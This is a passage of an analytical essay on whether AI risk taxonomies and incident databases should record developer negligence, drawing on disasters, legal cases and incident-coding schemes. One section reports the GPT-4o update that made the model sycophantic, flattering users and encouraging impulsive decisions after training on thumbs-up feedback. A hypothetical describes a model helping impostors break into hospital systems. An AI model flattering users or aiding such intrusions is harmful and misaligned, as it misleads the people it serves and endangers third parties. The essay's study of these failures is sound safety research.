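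Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of remedies that only appear to improve safety, such as appointing an official critic whom the company can ignore. Thiokol's engineers were free to object to the launch, but nobody had to act on their objections. Kroll and colleagues therefore focus on whether an organisation has agreed in advance which concerns will stop a launch.

Kroll and colleagues find a partial model in how large websites manage failures. Engineers and executives agree on how much downtime they will accept, and when a service exceeds that limit, they are expected to delay new features. Executives can usually overrule this, but they have to justify the decision afterwards. The arrangement works partly because the companies lose money when their sites go down. Kroll and colleagues doubt that companies will bind themselves in the same way when safety conflicts with their interests, and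 think regulation would then be necessary.

They also object to discussing "existential risk" from hypothetical future AI, which they think distracts from current harms. Their six lessons do not depend on that view, since a company may ignore its own researchers' findings whether the danger is to teenagers' mental health or to a city's water supply.

### Accidents that care would not prevent

Charles Perrow, whose work Hendrycks and colleagues used to explain organisational risks, would accept much less of this. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will fail even if everyone runs them carefully. Their parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves no time to think. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one creates new interactions.

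Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open while an indicator suggested that it had closed, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. But even this accident followed a warning. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send out new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

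Deepwater Horizon shows how the two kinds of explanation can combine. Before the negative pressure test, BP pumped leftover material into the well to avoid paying to dispose of it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, this material caused a false reading in one of the lines the crew was watching. This is the sort of hidden interaction Perrow described, and events then moved too fast for the crew to recover. But the interaction began with a decision to save money, and BP would have had a good chance of discovering the problem if it had repeated the test.

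Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because a part failed in the way engineers had warned it might. His theory and Kroll and colleagues' are therefore compatible for many disasters, but they disagree about how many are normal accidents. Kroll and colleagues also accept that accidents can happen when every part works as intended. They side with the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that new safeguards help if designers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system, and that removing a hazard is better still. If some AI systems turn out to be complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, careful operation will not make them safe, and any negligent act will be the decision to build or connect them.

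### Blame, reporting and just culture

Many safety researchers are wary of asking who was at fault, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and an organisation that does not hear about small mistakes cannot prevent large ones. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations with strong safety records investigate failures to improve the system, and do not treat blaming individuals as the main remedy. They also warn that an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, and cite Uber's test driver as an example.

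Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses from pilots and others in aviation. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

A workplace without blame would also protect someone who ignored an obvious danger. The psychologist James Reason and others therefore proposed a "just culture", which sorts conduct by how blameworthy it is. In one common version, a nurse who misreads a label has made an honest error and should receive support. A nurse who has got into the habit of skipping a check because everyone else does needs coaching, and the hospital needs to find out why staff skip it. A nurse who knowingly takes a serious risk without a good reason should be disciplined. To tell these cases apart, Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same in that situation. If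 so, punishing the individual will achieve little.

European Union aviation law includes a version of this. It protects staff who report their own mistakes, but not those responsible for gross negligence or wilful violations. Barbier drew a similar line between Transocean's crew and BP, although he did so to divide damages.

Just culture leaves room for negligence as a category because it mainly protects individual employees. A company can excuse a nurse's mistake and still owe the patient compensation. However, a company that fears lawsuits may prefer that its staff put nothing in writing, and AI liability rules face the same problem.

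The four disasters offer only limited support for the claim that blame keeps people quiet. The claim fits OceanGate, which dismissed the man who complained. But engineers at NASA and Thiokol put their objections in writing for years, and BP's senior engineer told the supervisor directly that the test had not succeeded. In these cases, a rule about what had to happen after someone objected would have helped more than additional reporting.

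### Warnings that led to nothing

Investigators look into disasters, so they see few of the cases in which people ignored similar warnings and nothing happened. This makes it hard to tell how well an ignored warning predicts disaster. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and that inquiries find ignored warnings in 9 of the 10. If 90 of the 990 safe projects also had ignored warnings, then about 9% of projects with ignored warnings (9 of 99) ended in disaster, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. The inquiries' findings would be the same if 891 of the safe projects had ignored warnings, but the disaster rate would then be 1% in both groups, and an ignored warning would predict nothing.

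The managers who debated Challenger's launch compared the temperatures of flights on which the O-rings had suffered heat damage. They saw no pattern, because damage had occurred in both cold and warm weather. But they had mistakenly left out the flights with no damage. When the Presidential Commission included these flights, the pattern was clear. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with only three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above.

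No one has assembled a comparable record of ignored warnings across industries or across AI companies. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that all research into reducing risk has a related limit, because an absence of problems does not show that a system is safe.

The selection problem weakens general claims, such as that most disasters are preventable or that ignored warnings usually end badly, more than it weakens a finding about a particular company. To decide that BP should have run the cement log, Barbier needed to know what BP's staff had noticed about this well and what the log would have cost, not how many other operators had skipped the log and been lucky. But a judge who has only read about blowouts may still overestimate how likely this one looked beforehand, and hindsight bias makes that mistake more likely. The risk of error is greatest when a precaution was expensive and the warning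 was vague, and much smaller when, as at BP, the precaution would have taken half a day and the company's own engineers doubted the cement.

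## What AI incident databases record about fault

Official inquiries are slow and expensive, and most harms involving AI never get one. The main public records are incident databases, which collect reports of AI harms and near misses. Their compilers work mostly from news articles, court filings and company statements. They can't question witnesses or demand internal email, which is how investigators learned about the warnings at NASA and BP.

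The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit. Anyone can submit a report. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, and the database's numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November.

### How an event becomes an incident

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a regulator's notice. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, which may have many reports attached. If someone sues over the event a year later, the lawsuit goes under the same incident.

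Before creating an incident record, the editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped to cause what happened, whether there was harm or a credible chain of events that nearly led to harm, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts. To judge causation, they consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

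Courts use a similar test in negligence cases, but they apply it to the defendant's carelessness. The Uber crash, for example, would pass the editors' test no matter how careful Uber had been, because the car was driving itself.

The editors describe each accepted event in about 500 characters and name the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the people harmed and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor tell them to include documented harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". Negligence is therefore a recognised source of incidents, but no field records which incidents involved it. Editors are supposed to leave out moral judgements and speculation about motives. This is sensible, since someone who has read only a few news articles is in a poor position to accuse a company of negligence.

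The causation rule also excludes some fairly clear examples of carelessness. If a company collects data for an AI project and exposes it through badly configured access controls, the event is outside the database's scope because no AI component caused the exposure.

### How coders classify incidents

Outside groups classify the incidents after the editors write them up. One scheme classifies them by entity, intent and timing, the three causal variables from Slattery and colleagues in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gave these counts for 988 incidents in July 2026.

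| Variable | Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Entity | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Timing | After deployment | 958 | 97% |
| | Before deployment | 22 | 2% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |

The "unintentional" label doesn't separate careful developers from careless ones. It also includes harm that happened because a user was careless with a system that worked as well as anyone could expect.

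The number of negligent incidents could be higher than 560, because some of the intentional ones may also involve negligence. If a fraudster clones someone's voice to deceive a relative, a coder will label the outcome intentional, even if the company that made the voice-cloning tool left out a cheap safeguard against obvious abuse. The variable allows only one answer, so the coder records the fraudster's intent and leaves out any negligence by the company.

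The timing variable has a similar problem. An incident can count as "after deployment" even if the most important mistake, such as cancelling a test, happened months before.

A language model assigns these labels. In a pilot study reported in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on a final answer for each. All eight language models tested matched the final answers on the causal variables at least as often as the experts had matched each other. The sample is small, but the labelling seems about as consistent as human coding. More accurate labels would still not identify negligent developers, because none of the labels covers how much care developers took.

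The experts agreed less on how severe the harm was, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Labelling incidents for reasonable care would require at least as much judgement, and probably more information than most incident reports contain.

Earlier schemes relied on human coders. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coded 100 incidents for their "probable level of intent". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 accidents, 24 unclear cases and 4 that were deliberate or expected. An incident counted as an accident if the system had acted unexpectedly. As in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, this test depends on what the people responsible expected rather than what they should have expected.

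CSET's second scheme comes closer to recording fault because it includes a question similar to a foreseeability test. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, coders had to decide whether an incident occurred in a setting "where we could expect harm to occur". They based their answer on general features, such as whether the system could affect physical objects and whether it was used for entertainment. They would therefore give the same answer for a delivery robot whether or not its maker had received fifty complaints about it.

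Another scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), focuses on technical causes. The most common cause on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is generalisation failure, in which a system performs poorly in situations unlike those it learned from. Coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential" to show how confident they are in the diagnosis, not whether the developer knew about the fault.

### The OECD's monitor and mandatory reports

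The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection. In September 2026, it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, which software had gathered from news articles. An AI system writes the reasons for classifying each event. These reasons concern whether the use of AI led to a recognised type of harm.

An OECD entry recorded in August 2026 describes ClarityCheck, a face search service that left more than 9 million facial images in an unsecured database. Atherton and McGregor's rule would probably keep this event out of the AI Incident Database. A researcher looking for careless companies could therefore get different results depending on which collection they searched. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* similarly argues that conflicting definitions of incidents and harms make it hard to do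 comparable research.

Mandatory company reports could contain more about causes. CSET found that China, the European Union, Brazil and Canada had enacted or proposed guidelines for mandatory reporting. Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but those that sign agree to give the authorities a root cause analysis of serious incidents. The analysis should cover failures of the company's safeguards, and the company should also report related patterns, such as near misses. This is much closer to what a judge would want to know, but the reports go to regulators, so they do little for a researcher who depends on public sources.

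### Risks that developers name and harms that happen

Incident databases can also help show which harms a developer could have foreseen. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the harms in the AI Incident Database with the risks that developers and researchers write about.

To see which risks developers report, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards, which describe what an AI model does and where it may fail, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of these the developer had left the standard template unchanged. They used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the sections with real content. They then sorted these mentions into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository and compared them with 967 risks in the repository and 869 incidents in the database as of January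 2025. The table gives the results for four of the domains.

| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of recorded harms) and technical failures (37% of mentions, compared with 24% of harms). Rao and colleagues consider malicious use and misinformation a blind spot for both developers and researchers.

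The percentages measure how often a subject comes up compared with other subjects, so they don't show that developers are negligent about misuse. A developer who mentions misuse once may take it very seriously. The comparison also counted duplicates, and about 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of another card's.

The study is better evidence about foreseeability. The model card for one text-to-video model included a warning that it "outputs realistic faces", but no explanation of what anyone might do with them. The database includes a case in which criminals used deepfake videos (realistic fabrications of real people) to defraud immigrants in Canada. Once several such cases are public, the maker of a new video generator can hardly claim that fraud was unforeseeable.

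Foreseeable misuse may be common. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analyzed 499 reported incidents and found that most arose from how people used the systems, and that the harm often fell on people other than the user. Classifying an incident as "use-related" does not determine whether the developer should have prepared for that use.

### Recording responses instead of causes

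In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) try to fill part of this gap with what they call a taxonomy of systemic AI failures. They combined 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC collection, then used a language model to extract what people had done in response to each incident. This worked for 6,893 articles.

The team compared these responses with an existing MIT list of ways to reduce AI risk and added four categories, covering system restrictions, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. About 40% of the labels the team assigned (9,629 of 23,994) belonged to subcategories that were not in the original list.

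Popchanovska and colleagues attribute failures to poor design, insufficient validation and weak governance, which together sound a lot like negligence, but they did not code the articles for those causes. Their categories sort what happened after an incident, and a response is weak evidence of earlier fault. Careful and careless companies alike may withdraw a product as soon as they learn of a problem. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because treating it that way would discourage repairs. "Avoidance and denial" is no more reliable a sign of fault, since companies that did nothing wrong also deny responsibility.

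### Two incidents coded for negligence

To judge whether a developer was negligent, someone classifying an incident would need to know what warnings the developer had received, whether similar incidents had happened before, what precautions were available, what they would have cost, and who decided not to take them. Two recent incidents show how much of this information is public.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's longer one, published three days later, to a good report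 on a service outage.

The longer statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually detailed. OpenAI had added a training signal that rewarded the model for answers users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their doubts, but launched it because users had responded well. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

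The testers' unease alone would make a weak case for negligence, because their comments were vague and the other evidence was favourable. The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that training on human preferences could encourage sycophancy. Yet OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for it, even though the company had just added a signal that can favour agreeable answers.

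However, OpenAI wrote its account after learning which of many possible problems had occurred. It did not estimate what a sycophancy test would have cost or how likely the test was to catch this problem. It also did not report whether the update had injured anyone, and a claimant would have to prove injury.

The other incident is more typical because outsiders know little about it. On November 9, 2026, the first day of an autonomous bus service in Toyooka, Japan, a bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. Nobody aboard was hurt. The city's notice, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, gave the cause as unknown and under investigation.

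In the table, "not disclosed" means that the information is missing from OpenAI's account or the city's notice.

| Fact needed | GPT-4o update | Toyooka bus |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | Internal discussion of sycophancy; testers' vague doubts | Not disclosed |
| Similar past incidents | None mentioned by OpenAI, but published research described the problem | Other autonomous driving incidents, not necessarily comparable |
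| Available precautions | A sycophancy test, a delay, or a trial with volunteers | An operator and a safety officer were aboard; other options not disclosed |
| Cost of further precautions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who decided | "We", with no names or positions | Not disclosed |

A coder using the MIT variables would probably label both incidents "unintentional". With the table, the coder could at least record some evidence of negligence in the first incident and no basis for a judgement in the second. Any negligence field would need a "cannot tell" option, which might well be the most common choice.

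Similar past incidents are the only item that a database can supply better than the company involved can. The AI Incident Database's editors link some incidents as "variants", which involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If a variant happens after the earlier incident became public, the developer had a warning.

The same reasoning applies to people who use AI. Popchanovska and colleagues describe several American lawyers whom courts punished for filing citations that a chatbot had invented. Two of them had to pay $5,000 in total, and a firm in California later had to pay $31,000. The first lawyers to make this mistake could argue that few people knew chatbots invented cases, but that argument was much harder to believe after the first fines made the news.

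### Press coverage, near misses and the missing denominator

A database that depends on public reports will miss events that nobody writes about. According to the AI Incident Database's history, the people who gathered its early incidents searched Google and opened promising links from the first three pages of results. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are still likely to be overrepresented. Harms inside private organisations are likely to be underrepresented, and those organisations also hold most of the evidence about warnings. A negligence field might even make the most open companies look worst, since OpenAI's critics can discuss what its testers noticed only because OpenAI published it.

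Uneven coverage also makes trends hard to interpret. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the proportion of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. These figures may mean that fraud is growing, or that journalists and victims find deepfakes easier to recognise and report than a badly designed hiring algorithm. The falling share of unintentional incidents is not evidence that developers have become more careful.

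The total counts can also change for reasons unrelated to new events. In March 2025, the AI Incident Database had 270 incidents in the domain of AI safety, failures and limitations. By July 2026 that domain had 261, although the database as a whole had grown, probably because someone reclassified old incidents.

CSET's coders found only 15 near misses among their 100 incidents. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a near miss usually requires something outside the system to have prevented the harm, such as a worker who cuts the power to a dangerous robot. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count. Errors that a developer finds in its own tests don't normally count either.

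The databases' inclusion rules are reasonable for a collection of harms, but they leave out most of the occasions on which precautions worked, so a researcher can't use them to compare developers who acted on a warning with developers who ignored one. Challenger's managers made a similar mistake when they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings.

The databases also lack a denominator, a measure of how much people use each system. Aviation uses passenger miles, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Without a similar measure for AI, it is hard to judge safety from the number of incidents. Suppose one company's chatbot causes 20 incidents in 10 billion conversations and another's causes 10 incidents in 1 billion. The first company has twice as many incidents but one-fifth the rate per conversation.

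The missing rate matters for judging individual companies as well as for comparing them, because the Hand formula requires the probability of harm, and incident counts alone can't provide it. A court or researcher would most likely have to get it from the developer's own tests and usage records.

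## How a negligence category could be defined, and the objections to it

A negligence field in an incident database or a risk taxonomy would need a definition that different people could apply in the same way. The post that started the debate, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, doesn't supply one. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) In the post, the machine learning researcher David Krueger mainly argued that the words "accident" and "misuse" mislead people about where the danger lies.

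### Krueger's case against "accident" and "misuse"

Krueger objects to the term "accident" because it suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming. He expects companies to deploy AI negligently or recklessly, without accounting for the harm to everyone else, and thinks this is normal for any technology with large side effects unless governments regulate it. He writes that developers should have known better and that some of them almost certainly did. He does not accept good intentions or a failure to predict exactly how a system would go wrong as an excuse.

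Krueger thinks "misuse" is no better because it suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to the world in return for a large personal benefit. The most likely catastrophe therefore comes from an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough. Krueger later added that he can accept either word alone and mainly objects to dividing AI risk between the two.

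Seb Farquhar, an AI safety researcher, read this as a claim about negligence. On his reading, Krueger sees a substantial chance of an existential catastrophe that is negligent but unintended, and thinks such events, which would fall between accident and misuse, may even make up most of the risk. Krueger illustrated his post with a slide of the legal grades of fault, but he did not propose a new category. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. A risk can be both negligent and structural, because incentives can push every company in an industry towards carelessness.

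### A working test

Three questions would turn Farquhar's middle category into something a coder could apply:

1. Could a competent developer have foreseen this kind of harm?
2. Was a reasonable precaution available?
3. Did the developer leave it out?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the developer was negligent. The questions cover breach but not causation or injury, so they also apply to near misses and to disasters that have not happened yet.

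The careless water company meets all three conditions, because a tester had seen the fault and proposed a test that nobody ran. The careful company does not meet the second, because no reasonable test would have revealed its defect. The reckless company also meets all three, so a scheme that keeps recklessness separate must also distinguish cases by whether anyone responsible knew of the danger.

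The answer to the first question depends on how broadly the coder describes the harm. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, about a fire caused by oil from a ship, the judges held that defendants are responsible only for the kind of damage a reasonable person should have foreseen. A later judgment in the BAILII legal database quotes Lord Simonds's remark in that case that after the event "even a fool is wise". Any developer can foresee that an AI system might do some harm, but hardly any could foresee a particular chain of failures in a particular town. A sensible middle course is to describe the harm at the level the missing precaution would have addressed. For the water company, that is an agent acting on false sensor readings.

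Foreseeing a harm does not make someone negligent if the harm was very unlikely. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball travelled almost 100 yards and injured a woman standing outside her house. The club knew this could happen, since batsmen had hit about six balls into the road in 38 years. The House of Lords still cleared the club of negligence, and Lord Porter wrote that an injury must be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it. But the likely harm in that case was an injury to one passer-by. A competent AI developer would take an equally small chance of thousands of deaths much more seriously.

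"Competent" could mean minimally competent or up to date with the best research. Peck and Hoch (1985), in *Liability of Engineers for Structural Design Errors*, found that American law protected structural engineers who met the minimum professional level, even if newer knowledge would have produced a safer design. They argued for a higher standard that would keep pace with research. The case for the higher standard is strong in a field that changes as fast as AI, since what most developers knew two years ago may be a poor guide to the dangers of a new model.

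### A fourth box or a rating

One way to use the test is to add negligence as a fourth category beside accident, misuse and structural risk. The alternative is to keep those three and rate how much fault each risk involves.

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) already includes such a rating, which classes failures as accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. A failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if nobody foresaw it but somebody could have. Unlike Critch and Russell's tree, this separates the careful water company from the careless one. A second rating records how hard the failure would have been to prevent.

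| Failure | Fault | Difficulty of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car kills a pedestrian | Negligent | Some |
| A factory robot in China impales a worker on steel spikes | Negligent | Trivial |
| A Tesla crashes after asking its driver to take over | Accidental | Great |
| Face recognition systems fail on Black people's faces | Negligent | Great |
| Software for predicting reoffending is biased against Black people | Accidental | Great |
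| Microsoft's chatbot Tay becomes racist within hours of starting to learn from Twitter users | Accidental | Some |
| Trading programs cause the flash crash of 2010 | Accidental and malicious | Great |

Scott and Yampolskiy admit that the ratings are partly subjective. Some are hard to defend. It is not obvious why one case of racial bias was negligent and the other accidental. Many people would also say that Microsoft should have expected Twitter users to teach a chatbot offensive language.

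Under the scheme, some failures that would have been very difficult to prevent also count as negligent. Under the Hand formula, the burden of a precaution counts in the developer's favour, so a coder using the three questions would check both ratings before calling anything negligent. Scott and Yampolskiy say their labels are unrelated to the legal terms, and they have no label for someone who foresaw a danger, did not want the harm and went ahead.

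*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes catastrophic risks along several dimensions instead of assigning each to a single category. It calls the categories in earlier work "fairly subjective".

The two designs give different results when a careless developer makes misuse easy. Suppose a company's model helps anyone who claims to be a security tester break into hospital computers. A cheap identity check would have stopped most impostors, but the company left it out, and criminals used the model to shut down several hospitals. With four boxes, an analyst must record either the criminals' misuse or the company's negligence. With a rating, the analyst can record both by filing the event under misuse and rating the company negligent. Scott and Yampolskiy's entry for the flash crash also has two ratings, but it doesn't assign each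 one to a particular party, as a better scheme would.

The company might reply that the criminals' choice broke the chain of causation between its carelessness and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that it would be "unconscionable" to let developers with weak safeguards rely on this defence. The paper would allow it only for sophisticated jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Coders could apply the same standard to the second question and expect a developer to block easy tricks but not every ingenious one.

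A fourth category also works badly when competition leads a company to cut corners. Krueger thinks most of the danger is structural and also expects developers to be negligent, so he would have to split a single danger between two categories. A rating lets an analyst record both the competitive pressure on the companies and how each one responded to it.

Competitive pressure doesn't necessarily make a precaution unreasonable. Suppose a two-month delay for testing would cost a company $100 million in profit, and its competitors would gain $90 million of that. The $90 million is a transfer between companies, so their combined loss is only $10 million. If the burden in the Hand formula is the cost to society, as it is in Shavell's model, $10 million is the better starting point. The company could still argue that its competitors' systems are more dangerous than its own and that a delay would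 put more of them into use. That may be true, but the company would need evidence for it.

The rating is the better design for both cases, but a separate category is harder to overlook. Google DeepMind used its four areas of risk to decide what its safety plan would cover, and a rating for each area might not have changed that decision.

### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

Several readers of Krueger's post did not think that calling something an "accident" removes blame. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded much more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of a driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and "accidentally" drives into a shop. He also noted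 that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Another reader, Olivier Coutu, replied that people in road safety are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that the driver should not be blamed.

Surveys give Shah and Byrnes some support. Girasek, in *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word “Accident”?*, reviewed eleven studies from seven countries. Between 56% and 89% of respondents thought events causing injury were preventable, even though the questions called them accidents. But Krueger's complaint is mainly about foresight, and people can think an event was preventable without thinking anyone should have foreseen it.

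A negligence rating would be useful regardless of who is right about the word "accident". Byrnes wants to call every bad outcome an accident if the AI did something its designers never wanted, however negligent they were. If everyone used the word that way, it wouldn't indicate how careful the designers had been, and a rating would add that information.

Byrnes also thinks the distinction between intended and unintended catastrophes is useful for newcomers, who tend to assume that anyone warning about AI catastrophe means one caused on purpose. *Proposal*, a forum post, likewise recommends telling people who ask about misuse that the concern is accident risk. A rating would keep this benefit because it leaves the accident category in place.

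### Psychology, incentives and politics

Another reader suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger, who worked at the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that researchers who don't feel reckless in their daily work would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. He also feared that people would argue about developers' states of mind instead of studying the AI. He thought the problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, since people also use it for mishaps like a broken plate.

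Like the legal standard, the three questions are about what a competent developer could have foreseen and what this one did, so a coder can answer them without knowing what anyone felt. The coder must still consider the AI, because judging what was foreseeable requires knowing how such systems fail. But this does not fully answer Bensinger's worry about how researchers would hear the word "negligence". It would be safer to ask a team whether it ran a particular test than whether it was negligent.

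Krueger warned in his reply to Shah that if people talk about developers' blame, they may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. This is a good reason not to move careless companies out of the structural category and into a separate one. If negligence were a rating instead, an analyst who found that nearly every company in an industry was negligent would have evidence that the cause was structural.

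A reader called Dagon argued that the distinction between accidental and negligent is "always a bit political". Dagon said that drawing it means assigning blame by imagining what would have happened in other possible worlds, which is practically impossible. Dagon added that people would correctly see a change of wording as an attempt to shift responsibility onto particular companies.

Courts do compare real events with imagined ones, as the Second Circuit did when it asked whether an attendant could have saved the *Anna C*. But they often have sworn testimony, which someone coding news reports lacks. Dagon's worry about politics is also reasonable. Scott and Yampolskiy list Chinese censorship software as an intentional failure because many Western observers would consider the results harmful, even though it did exactly what its makers wanted.

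Leaving fault out also has political effects, because it gives careless companies the same label as unlucky ones. A practical compromise is to publish the evidence for each of the three answers next to the rating, so that readers who distrust the coder can judge for themselves.

### Judging decisions after the disaster

Even an impartial coder usually knows the outcome of the case. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this matters with 76 Stanford undergraduates, who watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a new drawbridge. Ice or debris might collect under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under the instructions, which followed the Hand formula, the city should pay for an operator only if the annual probability of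 a preventable flood was above 10%.

One group saw the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The others saw nearly identical evidence as a trial, in which the city had not hired one, a barge and ice had blocked the river, and a flooded bakery was suing. In one version of the trial, the judge warned participants about hindsight and told them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

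| Group | Favoured hiring an operator, or held the city liable |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most people at the trial thus condemned a decision that three-quarters of the planning group would have made. The warning made almost no difference.

The experiment was small, and the students decided without discussing the case as a jury would. They received no instructions about the burden of proof, which would normally favour the city. A trial may also put people in a mood to assign blame in a way that a planning hearing does not. But the trial groups also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood, which suggests that knowing the outcome changed their view of the risk itself.

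This is a serious problem for any negligence field in an incident database, since every coder would, like the trial groups, already know the outcome. One remedy is to give coders only documents from before the release and not tell them what happened. That would work for internal test results but not for newspaper reports of a disaster. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the more successful attempts to reduce the bias made people write down reasons things might have turned out differently. For the sycophantic GPT-4o update, a coder could list the other faults that the testers' vague doubts might equally have pointed to. If the list was long, the doubts were weak evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen this fault.

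People classifying future risks don't know the outcome, so hindsight should affect them less. But a scenario that ends in catastrophe can have a similar effect, because it tells them the outcome. They may also make the opposite mistake and underestimate the probability of a global AI catastrophe because one has never happened. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people might do this with unprecedented events.

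### When nobody knows how to make a system safe

The hardest objection concerns the competent developer in the first question. Engineers know how to test a water treatment system with faulty sensors, so it is fair to compare a company with others that run such tests. But nobody has a reliable way to make an AI system safe if it is much more capable than people. If even the best developer could not make such a system safe, it is unclear what standard the others have failed to meet.

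When two hotel walkways collapsed in Kansas City in 1981 and killed 114 people, investigators could compare the walkways with building codes. According to Peck and Hoch, they failed at 53% of the minimum load the codes required. AI developers have no comparable figure. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) states that it cannot give general conditions under which an AI agent's attitude to risk would make its developers reckless. That depends on how much effort reducing the risk would take, how large the harm could be, and whether compensation could repair it.

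Without an external standard, developers might set their own. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes an English rule under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their colleagues accepts. Frontier developers could defend one another by agreeing that it is acceptable to release systems they cannot fully control. But the rule also requires the practice to withstand logical scrutiny, and under Hand's opinion about tugboat radios, an American court can find a whole industry careless.

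Part of a standard may already exist. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, partly from guidance by the US standards agency NIST, that accepted practice for frontier developers is to document their testing and safety measures throughout development and to have a plan for halting work on a system that proves unacceptably risky. It cites a 2024 assessment suggesting that many developers had no such plan, and concludes that they were probably already breaching a duty unless they had unpublished policies. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that developers who have safety logs and risk assessments have a duty to act on them.

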